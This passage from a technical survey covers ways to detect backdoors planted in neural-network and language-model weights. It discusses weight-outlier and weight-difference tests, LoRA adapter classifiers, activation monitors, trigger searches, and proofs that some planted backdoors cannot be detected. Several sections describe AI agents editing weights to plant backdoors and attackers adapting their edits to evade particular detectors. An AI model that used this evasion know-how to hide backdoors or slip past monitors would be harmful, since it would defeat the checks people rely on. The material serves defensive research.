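A recent experiment had much better results on larger models. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 planted backdoors in models that interpret images and text and have about 0.9 billion to 4.3 billion weights. The agents edited the weights directly, without training, and changed at most 0.023% of them.

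A language-model agent then judged whether a model's weights showed signs of editing. It could read the weights but not run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered images. It flagged all seven backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

According to the agent's log, it relied on three signs:

- A few layers had unusually large norms or a low-rank disturbance, while the layers next to them were smooth.
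- Some image filters and connecting weights sent signals through channels that the model otherwise hardly used.
- Some weights near the output lined up with the vector for a particular word, such as "Safe", and suppressed its opposite.

This is outlier analysis with an investigator who can follow up each clue, and it suggests that sparse edits made this way are easy to find. But seven models is a small sample, and a detector that misses about a third of such backdoors would still have a 5% chance of catching all seven.

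The result doesn't apply to dense changes, because all three signs come from concentrated edits. The agents that planted the backdoors built a circuit from a small number of neurons, and that circuit had to overpower the rest of the model. Garg and colleagues' attack spreads its changes over the whole network. It doesn't have to leave a disturbed layer between smooth neighbours or a private channel to follow, and any alignment with the target class may be too weak in each layer to distinguish from chance. A rank-1 edit to one matrix, like those by Liu and colleagues, is an intermediate case. An auditor might find such an edit if it stands out among the matrix's singular values, but by the earlier calculation the 0.54% edit is too weak to do so.

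### Weights that are naturally large

A sensitive test will also flag models that nobody has tampered with, because some weights are outliers by chance and others are large because of the model's architecture. Dabholkar and colleagues' auditor found weights of the second kind and had to check whether they were a standard feature of the design or a hidden route to one output word, which a simple cut-off can't determine.

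Reese and colleagues warn that compressing a model through pruning or quantisation can change its weight distribution in ways that resemble a backdoor or conceal one. A detector trained on uncompressed models may therefore mistake a compressed clean model for a backdoored one.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in every thousand models in a public repository has a backdoor, and a defender screens 10,000 of them with a test as accurate as Fields and colleagues' was on polygon triggers. The test would probably catch all ten backdoored models, but it would also flag about 380 clean ones. A weight test also produces only a score, not a trigger that would prove a flagged model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then searching the flagged models for triggers.

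## What does comparison with a trusted original reveal?

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine only the difference, ΔW. In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker moves every weight in one row by 0.0005, which raises that row's z-score by less than 0.2 when the defender has only the suspect model. The same change is obvious in ΔW, even if the publisher has also fine-tuned the model honestly.

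Suppose honest fine-tuning added independent random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. An ordinary row of ΔW then has a norm of 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.050. The target row contains both the noise and the attacker's change, which point in unrelated directions, so its norm is

√(0.050² + 0.050²) ≈ 0.071

The norms of ordinary rows vary by only about 0.00035, which puts the target row more than 50 standard deviations above them.

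Subtracting the original weights makes the attacker's changes easier to detect because the original weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, twenty times the size of those changes. After subtraction, only the legitimate changes can hide the attacker's. The legitimate changes would have to be nearly five times as large, about 0.0024 per weight, to bring the target row's z-score down to 3.

If the attacker alters all 1,000 rows of the layer in the same pattern, no single row stands out, but the change is detectable in the matrix as a whole. The largest singular value of ΔW is about 1.58, compared with 0.066 for the noise alone.

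### Edits to a few rows

Comparison is easiest when the backdoor is almost the only change. Tanveer compared attacked language models with their originals by calculating the norm of each row of ΔW, the difference in weights, and flagging rows whose norm had a z-score above 3. The attack on Phi-2 had changed about 0.0002% of the weights, in the two matrices that turn words into numbers and back, and the highest z-score was 226.

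The edit barely changed the model's predictions when the trigger was absent. On eight prompts without it, the attacked model and the original had the same most likely next word at every position, and the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions was 0.000015. The divergence between two copies of GPT-2 trained on the same text with different random seeds was 0.0566, almost 3,800 times as large.

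A z-score of 226 mostly reflects the size of the matrix. If one row out of n changes and the others stay exactly the same, its z-score is √(n − 1), however small the change. Phi-2's two matrices have 51,200 rows each, so the highest possible score is 226.3. The test detected that only one row had changed, which a defender who expected an exact copy could also have learned by listing the weights that differ.

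An outlier also does not prove that a backdoor works. Tanveer found z-scores of 105 and 92 in attacked copies of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model, but neither copy produced the attacker's text.

The row test is much less useful on a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes most rows and changes some far more than others. Tanveer compared two fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, one trained on poisoned data and one on clean data. Their highest z-scores were 14.64 and 14.08, both far above the cut-off and too close together to show which model has the backdoor.

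Tanveer's project, Neural Sentinel, also includes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. In a trial on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a user who rejected every flagged model would have rejected all 22. The trial doesn't test weight comparison, because Tanveer ran it without reference models and the "backdoored" label depended on the models' text output. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models.

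In nine further runs, Tanveer tried to plant a backdoor without making the edit stand out in ΔW. None produced the attacker's text. Hiding the edit may therefore make the attack harder, but nine runs are weak evidence that a more persistent attacker would fail.

### Honest changes are not random noise

The weight changes made by honest fine-tuning are far from independent, contrary to the assumption in the opening calculation. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took two unrelated fine-tunes of the same language model, neither of which had a backdoor, and scored every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary by how strongly each model's weight change acted on it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so about 60% of the variation in one model's scores was predictable from the other's.

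Fine-tuning seems to amplify certain directions that are already strong in the original model, whatever the new task is, so a defender who looks for outliers in ΔW will find them in clean models too. The defender needs several clean fine-tunes of the same original to learn which outliers are normal.

Benign fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little. In Khilar's clean fine-tunes, the norm of ΔW was 0.06% to 0.11% of the original weights' norm. Liu and colleagues made a rank-1 edit that was too weak to stand out in the suspect model's weights, yet its norm was 0.54% of its matrix's norm, roughly five to nine times the relative size of Khilar's changes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that an edit too small to notice in the weights can still dominate the difference from the original.

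### Finding the trigger in the weight difference

A row's norm measures how much the row changed in total. Measuring the change's effect on one particular input is often more revealing. In the 10,000-feature example, the attacker's change raises the logit by 5 on the triggered input, while benign noise of 0.0005 per weight typically shifts it by 0.05. The attack's effect is 100 times as large as the noise's, although adding the attack makes the row's norm only 1.4 times as large. Even with noise of 0.0024 per weight, which almost hides the attack in the norms, the attack's effect on the triggered input is about 20 times the typical shift from noise.

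The defender doesn't know the triggered input, but a language model's vocabulary is finite, so Khilar tries every token in it.

Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user instead. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which left the answer unchanged, so a method could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase. Training did not alter the embedding table, which holds each token's initial list of numbers, so the easier approach of looking for tokens whose entries had changed would not work.

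The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each one after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". Record x, the average list of numbers that reaches each layer.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's to get ΔW. For each token, calculate ‖ΔW x‖, the size of the difference that this makes to a layer's output.
3. Repeat step 2 for every pair among five other clean fine-tunes. This gives ten scores for each token, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s.
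4. Convert the suspect's score for each token to z = (‖ΔW x‖ − μ) / s.
5. Do this at several places in the early layers and keep each token's highest z. Report the token with the highest z of all, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

The defender does not have to run the suspect model. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

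Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Comparison with clean fine-tunes was essential. Khilar tested the method with and without the standardisation in step 4 in three cases, and it found the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it.

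The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score from a group of clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In one test, two of six other clean models also exceeded it because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model. A defender who doesn't know how the publisher trained a model should therefore allow for the overall size of the change before treating a high score as suspicious.

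The method failed against attackers who knew how it worked. An attacker who knew which layers it examined reduced recovery to none of 16 models, and did so without weakening the backdoor in half of them. Another attacker, who knew the formula, reduced recovery from two out of two to none at each of four settings, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change.

Even then, in all eight models from the second of these attacks, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method could examine, though another token scored higher elsewhere. A defender who took the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger in every model. Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

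The method can find a trigger without finding the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had detected a side effect of learning the trigger, and the other weights were enough to keep the backdoor working. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model where further training had destroyed the backdoor.

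A defender should therefore treat the reported token as a lead and test it. In six models, deleting the reported token from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

None of Khilar's attackers limited how far each weight could move. A limit like the one in Garg and colleagues' attack would not obviously help them hide, because the method adds up the effects of many weights on one token. A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works on larger models, since the 14 successes came from models with about 360 million weights and Khilar did not run the full method on any model above 500 million.

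### Low-rank adapters

Many publishers distribute a fine-tune as an adapter instead of a whole model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, for each matrix it adapts. Their product is the weight difference:

ΔW = BA

The defender therefore receives ΔW directly and doesn't need to subtract the original weights. If B has 16 columns, ΔW has rank at most 16, so there are at most 16 nonzero singular values to examine.

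Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each adapter in 20 numbers. They take one layer and calculate five statistics for each of the four matrices in its attention mechanism, which combines information from different words:

- the largest singular value
- the ℓ2 size of ΔW
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
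- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few singular values dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The third and fourth statistics differ between the two small matrices used earlier to explain rank. The matrix with identical rows has singular values of 0.2 and 0, so the largest has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. The matrix with the reversed sign has two equal singular values, so the largest has a share of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69.

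The researchers expected a backdoor to produce a concentrated change because it links a simple trigger to a simple response. For each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, they trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, setting aside a fifth of them to choose the cut-off. All three regressions correctly classified every adapter in tests on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an earlier version of the work that covered only the Llama model, reported 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false alarms.

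The size of the change was a poor indicator of a backdoor. Used alone, the largest singular value and the ℓ2 norm had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The three statistics that describe the shape of the change reached 0.75 to 0.98, though the best one was different for each model family.

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The test data were also fairly similar to the training data. The poisoned adapters in both sets used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and a short phrase, and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would recognise a new kind of backdoor or an unfamiliar kind of clean adapter. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

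PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, also needs labelled examples of clean and poisoned adapters. According to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it feeds the adapter's parameters to a learned classifier without first reducing them to a few statistics.

These methods may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle in which the AUC of an adapter detector fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A cut-off chosen for one model did not work for the other. TrojAI's researchers similarly found that weight analysis worked less well as models grew.

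### Using the weight difference to monitor inputs

The singular values of a weight change measure how concentrated it is, and its singular vectors show which directions it affects. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use those directions to detect a trigger when somebody uses it. Their method needs the original model and ordinary traffic, but no examples of the backdoor.

One detection method examines the two matrices in each layer that write the outputs of the attention mechanism and the feed-forward block into the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. For each matrix, it computes ΔW, the difference between the suspect model's weights and the trusted original's, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW. While the suspect model runs, the method measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with each direction at every token.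 It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

A simple argument limits the false alarms. If a direction has already produced n − 1 values from similar traffic, the next value has a probability of 1/n of being the new highest and 1/n of being the new lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

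2t / n

Monitoring 40 directions in each of 29 layers gives 1,160 directions. After 45,000 normal inputs, the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because unusual inputs tend to set records in several directions at once.

The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored model that stopped refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. Some backdoors were planted with LoRA, some by fine-tuning all the weights, and some by poisoning the human feedback used in training. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the method flagged, first from the prompt alone and then after the model had answered.

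| Training method | Trigger type | Flagged from prompt | Flagged after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | badnet | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | ctba | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | mtba | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRA | sleeper | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | vpi | 97.0% | 100% |
| All weights | badnet | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | ctba | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | mtba | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Poisoned feedback | badnet | 99.7% | 99.8% |

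Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model with mtba, an attack that uses several alternative triggers. They attribute its low score to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic. But when they trained a replacement with rarer words, the rate after the answer rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words explain at most part of the low score.

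Detection also depended on the quality of the backdoored models. In an earlier version of the work, the fully fine-tuned models often wrote incoherently because their training data was poor, and the method flagged 56% to 99% of triggered inputs after the answer. With better data, the rates rose to those in the table.

The monitor first needs a period of normal traffic to establish its normal range of values. If the trigger appears during that period, its values become part of the range. The range also widens each time the monitor flags an input, so a second use of the same trigger may go undetected. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the monitor is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

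If an attacker reorders the model's neurons, the suspect's weights no longer line up with the original's, which undermines any method that subtracts one from the other. The defender would at least notice the tampering, because the difference, ΔW, would be far larger than legitimate fine-tuning could produce.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the suspect model's own singular vectors without subtracting an original model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so the reference model made the method much more dependable.

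### Asking a language model to judge the change

All these methods look for unusual changes, but users often pay to have unusual changes made. A company might ask a supplier to make its coding model send requests to a new server, and the resulting weight difference could look just like an attack. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore had a language model compare a one-page summary of the weight difference with a short brief describing what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

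Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a model with about 270 million weights, to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model replace the task's server address, which ended in ".test", with one ending in ".invalid".

A fixed script wrote the summary, half of which listed words that aligned with the strongest singular vectors of ΔW. For the other half, the script passed the vectors for 115 tokens from sample answers through the last feed-forward block of both models, then listed the words that the fine-tuned block promoted more than the original did. In one backdoored model, the summary showed that the block now promoted "invalid" when given the token "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. Such a summary can show the trigger's effect but cannot show the trigger itself.

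GPT-6 Astra then judged each summary. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, so its distinguishing advantage was about 83 percentage points. The table shows its results for different changes.

| What the fine-tuned model does | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirects requests to ".invalid" (main backdoor) | 40 of 47 |
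| Redirects requests to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirects requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Sends an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Follows a harmful rule suggested by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Follows a harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |
| Redirects requests to ".invalid", as the brief allows | 1 of 47 |
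| Follows no hidden rule | 7 of 320 |

Like backdoors, the harmless rules had a trigger, which made the model rename a variable or add an innocuous line to a request. In four of the 16 reviews, GPT-6 Astra reported such a rule but judged it no threat. When the brief allowed the main redirect, GPT-6 Astra stopped flagging nearly all the models with that redirect. A detector that uses only the weights cannot distinguish changes the user wanted from those the user did not, because the weights are the same in both cases.

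Bulut also trained 640 clean models on data containing ".invalid" addresses, but only in tasks that asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of these models. This test is weak evidence about its judgement because the word almost never appeared in those models' summaries.

Detection depended mostly on the summary. When Bulut removed the lines that showed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other lines. A short script that looked for new words in server addresses found 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 7. Across all the main tests, the language model's advantage over the script was not statistically significant.

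The method worked best on the kind of change that Bulut had designed the summary to show. It caught 15 of 16 backdoors when the attacker had poisoned 22% of the training examples, but 11 of 16 when the attacker had poisoned 4%. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion weights, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the summary.

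An earlier pilot by Bulut shows how much a close comparison can help. A language model received the weights and wrote its own code to analyse them. Given one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but when it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. Few defenders have a clean version of the same fine-tune, and anyone who did could use it instead of the suspect model.

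Bulut's summary was not useful for adapters. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, because they changed only the attention mechanism and left the last feed-forward block unchanged. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector that examines the attention matrices, but it has to learn from examples of poisoned adapters.

Running the models exposed more backdoors than examining their weights. Bulut gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same six sample tasks with their answers, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoored models still usually gave "invalid" a higher probability than the original did. Given this list instead of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters.

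## Can a suspect model be exposed by disturbing it and watching its behaviour?

A backdoor that isn't visible in the weights still has to change the model's answer when the trigger appears. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can disturb the suspect model's inputs or internal calculations and check whether it wrongly picks one class far more often than the others. These methods need no reference model, though most need some clean data.

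### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), started from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean model put every image in one class requires large changes to the images. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that puts every image in the target class can't be larger than the trigger.

Their method searches for that alteration. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern of coloured pixels, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image x becomes

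x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class, the defender uses gradient descent to search for the m and Δ that minimise the classification loss for that class plus λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The software adjusts λ during the search so that the candidate trigger still makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to that class. The defender then uses the MAD test to compare mask sizes across classes and flags any class whose mask is unusually small, with a score above 2.

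Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 16, 55, 60, 62, 68, 72, 78, 80, 84 and 90. The median is 70 and the MAD is 10, or 14.8 after scaling. The first class scores (70 − 16) / 14.8 = 3.6, so the defender flags it. The second scores only 1.0. A mask of more than about 40 pixels would pass. Five backdoors in the same model would also pass. If five of the ten masks had a size of 16, the median would fall to 44 and the MAD would rise to 28, so each of the five would score 0.7.

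Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Searching that model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) avoided the search by running the MAD test on heatmaps of the pixels that raise each class's score. This took 54 seconds on a traffic-sign model, compared with 557 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

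Neural Cleanse misses several kinds of backdoor:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image.
- **Backdoors to many classes.** On the same task, detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 classes had one.
- **Triggers that work on only some classes.** The defender has to search every pair of original and target class, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes.
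- **Triggers that aren't fixed patterns.** Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, give changes of image style as an example.
- **Dormant backdoors.** In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), full-precision models whose backdoor appeared only after rounding usually scored below 2.

A small mask doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found a near-perfect trigger for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an aeroplane.

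Neural Cleanse remains a common benchmark. Both *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) use it to test new attacks.

### Noise chosen to cause errors

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on 60 models with triggers that differed from image to image, and it detected none of them. Their method disturbs the network's neurons instead of its inputs. They expect noise on a clean model's neurons to spread errors over all the classes. In a backdoored model, some neurons form a shortcut to the target class, so noise on them should push errors towards that class.

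The method has four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. Neither δ nor ξ may exceed a set limit.
2. Choose these factors by projected gradient descent, the method behind Garg and colleagues' attack, so that the model makes as many errors as possible on clean images.
3. Find a mask that separates the features supporting correct answers from the rest, just before the last layer. Keep only the rest.
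4. Classify clean images with the noise and mask in place, and flag the model if its answers concentrate on one wrong class.

The third step is included because noise alone gave results that varied with its random starting point. Adding the mask barely affected clean models but sharply reduced the accuracy of backdoored ones.

To use BAN, the defender needs 1% as many clean images as the training set contains, which is 500 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, BAN flagged 290 of 300 backdoored models and none of 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 158 of the same 300, also without false alarms. BAN doesn't search class by class, so it took only 56 seconds on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 model and 19 minutes on a 200-class one.

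Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) later tested ten defences, including Neural Cleanse and BAN, against a range of attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. The results depended on both the attack and the defence, and no defence reliably indicated how well hidden a backdoor was. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) re-tested BAN's repair step, which follows detection, and found that other triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images afterwards.

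### Noise that drowns the input

In *ProP*, Ren and Li (2024) add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the output of each layer, which is large enough that the input no longer matters. They then feed in arbitrary images or random pixels and count how often the model predicts each class. They expect a backdoored model to predict the target class nearly every time, because that class takes up too large a share of the model's possible outputs.

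They summarise the counts in a "benign score":

β = (1 − p_max) × s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the share of runs in which the model chose its most frequent class, s_all is the standard deviation of all the classes' shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the most frequent class. A model that always chooses one class scores 0. The formula's weakness is that the score is also 0 if one class receives 20% of the answers and nine others receive 8.9% each, although no class dominates.

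On three image datasets, clean models had average scores of 0.305 to 0.576, while backdoored models averaged 0.024 or less, apart from one group at 0.099. A cut-off chosen from these results separated all the clean models from the backdoored ones. The method requires only repeated runs of the model, without labelled data or optimisation. It was less dependable on small networks. On traffic signs, a backdoored network with six convolutional layers scored 0.253, while one with nine scored 0.003.

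Ren and Li give Neural Cleanse an average accuracy of 97.06%, while Xu and colleagues measured 60.56%, so the two figures can't come from the same set of attacks. Ren and Li's figure for BAN, 97.22%, matches the average in the BAN paper, so their comparison probably combines results from different experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that ProP is more accurate than the other methods.

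ProP may succeed partly because the target class's weights in the last layer have an unusually high average, as Fields and colleagues found. Large noise followed by a ReLU function produces large positive features at random, and these favour the class with the highest average weight. If that is the explanation, ProP would miss a dense change that raises about as many of the target class's weights as it lowers.

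### Changing a language model's attention weights

Some text triggers have no fixed words but might be a poetic style or a certain sentence structure, so a search has no phrase to reconstruct. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for such backdoors by changing the model until it makes a chosen error on a few texts, then checking whether it makes the same error on others. In a backdoored model, they expect the change to activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, which should cause the same error on nearly every text.

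The defender starts with a general collection of text and keeps passages that the suspect classifies with at least 90% confidence. For each pair of classes, the procedure is then as follows:

1. Take up to 80 passages from the first class.
2. Use projected gradient descent to change three weight matrices in one attention layer, within a limit, until the model assigns these passages to the second class.
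3. Run the changed model on other passages from the first class. For each one, record the second class's logit minus the highest logit among the remaining classes.
4. Sort these differences into bins 0.5 wide and calculate the entropy of the result, which is low when most of them fall into a few bins.

The detector flags the model if the entropy for any pair is below 2.0. Differences spread evenly over eight bins would give an entropy of 2.08, just above the threshold. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

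Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned 1,080 backdoored models and tested CLIBE on these and 960 clean ones. Its average AUC was above 0.95. It did worst on sentence-structure triggers that worked on only one class, finding 58% of backdoored models and raising false alarms on 7.5% of clean ones. A scan took about six minutes for a model with two classes and up to 13 minutes for one with four.

The researchers also tried to evade CLIBE. Freezing the layer that CLIBE changes didn't help the attacker, because the other layers still carried signs of the backdoor. Poisoning less of the training data helped a little, but it also weakened the attack. When the poisoned share fell from 10% to 1%, the average attack success rate fell to 85%, and CLIBE still found 80% of the backdoored models.

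Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two made few errors on texts with known kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts followed by a machine-written continuation. They suspect a backdoor, but the added text could also cause this error without one, by diluting the toxic part.

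### Does spreading a backdoor hide it from noise?

BAN, ProP and CLIBE were tested on backdoors that came from training on poisoned data, with no cap on how far each weight could move. These changes are also dense, so the results show that noise can expose a dense backdoor. Zeng and colleagues also adapted CLIBE to text generators that become toxic when a trigger appears. It found all 20 backdoored copies of one model with 1.3 billion weights and 80% of the backdoored copies of another, without false alarms. These backdoors were also dense, because they came from LoRA adapters. However, the defender has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

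Backdoors seem harder to detect when the backdoored model stays close to a clean one, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, or when the backdoor is less concentrated. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Grond, an attack designed not to rely on conspicuous neurons, that resisted five detectors of backdoored models. Tajalli and colleagues later found that, of the ten attacks they measured, Grond left the least concentrated trace in the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also reports that detectors of this kind failed on its sparse signal masked by dither. None of these experiments varied the perturbation budget while keeping everything else, including the trigger, the same.

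The 10,000-feature example shows why spreading a change might help hide it. Suppose a defender shifts each feature that reaches the target row by 0.3, either up or down.

| | Clean row | Dense change | One-weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift in the logit from random noise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| Largest rise that chosen noise can cause | 23.94 | 23.97 | 25.43 |

Random noise exposes the one-weight edit because the large weight multiplies the noise in one feature by about 5. In the dense change, the effects of 10,000 tiny weight changes nearly cancel out. Carefully chosen noise doesn't expose the dense change either, because it can affect the output far more through the original weights than through the planted changes. The difference of 0.03 between the clean and dense rows is well within the chance variation among clean rows. This example covers only one layer. A backdoor that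 runs through many layers may respond more strongly, since noise in early layers can activate the shortcut in later ones.

Detectors that change weights also face a general limit. Suppose it takes a weight change of at least size R to push a clean model's answers on ordinary inputs towards some class, and the attacker's change has size d. A detector that changes the backdoored model's weights by a further r moves them at most r + d away from the clean model's, so it can't push the answers towards that class unless r is at least R − d.

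For Garg and colleagues' 20-layer classifier at ε = 0.01, d was 6.88% of the size of the original weights. If R were 30%, the defender would still need a change of at least 23% to push the backdoored model. A small planted change therefore makes a model at most slightly easier to push. This limit applies when the defender may change any weight. BAN and CLIBE restrict their changes, so the difference they measure could be larger, and the limit doesn't cover ProP's noise. Zeng and colleagues' theorem in support of CLIBE doesn't resolve this, because it compares two fully trained models and doesn't require them to be close together.

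Whether Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor depends more on the trigger than on where the attacker stored the backdoor. Garg and colleagues did not run this test, but their trigger was a black square covering 25 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. At ε = 0.01 the square worked on 99.78% of images, so a 25-pixel mask would meet the search's 99% target and would score 3.0 in the ten-class example. At ε = 0.005 the square worked on only 90.62% of images, so the search might need a larger mask. A smaller ε could therefore help the attacker evade this test too, but only by making the backdoor less reliable.

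## Can a planted change be proved undetectable?

To prove a backdoor undetectable, researchers have to rule out all efficient detectors, including those nobody has invented yet. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Researchers use a method from cryptography called a reduction to show that any efficient detector could be used to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For backdoors hidden in weights, that problem is usually sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

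### A secret direction in noise

Suppose a defender receives 10,000 lists of 10,000 numbers each and has to choose between two hypotheses:

- **Noise:** every number is independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, written N(0, I).
- **Noise with a spike:** the variance is 1 + θ along one secret direction v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, written N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The direction v has length 1 and only k nonzero entries, which is why the problem is called sparse. If k = 50 and θ = 0.6, someone who knows v can take the dot product of each list with v and get 10,000 numbers with a variance of 1.6 instead of 1. Chance typically changes such a variance by about 0.014, so the spike is easy to detect.

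A defender who doesn't know v can't find the 50 positions that matter by checking the variance at each position in the lists. The variance at those 50 is 1.012, less than one standard deviation above normal, while the most extreme of 10,000 ordinary positions is about four standard deviations from normal. The largest singular value of the whole table doesn't help either, because it is about 200 for pure noise and a spike with θ below 1 hardly changes it. Trying every set of 50 positions would work, but there are about 10¹³⁵ of them.

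The evidence is therefore in the data, but no known efficient method can extract it. The belief that none exists rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a random network of 10,000 people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends has about 20 members. Checking every group would reveal a planted group of 50, but known efficient methods find planted groups only when they have around √10,000 = 100 members or more. The conjecture is that no efficient method can detect much smaller groups. Mathematicians have shown that an efficient test for sparse PCA would make this possible, so no such test exists if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

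### A backdoor in random weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron applies random Gaussian weights to the input, then a ReLU. The network answers "yes" if the average output of the hidden neurons exceeds a threshold.

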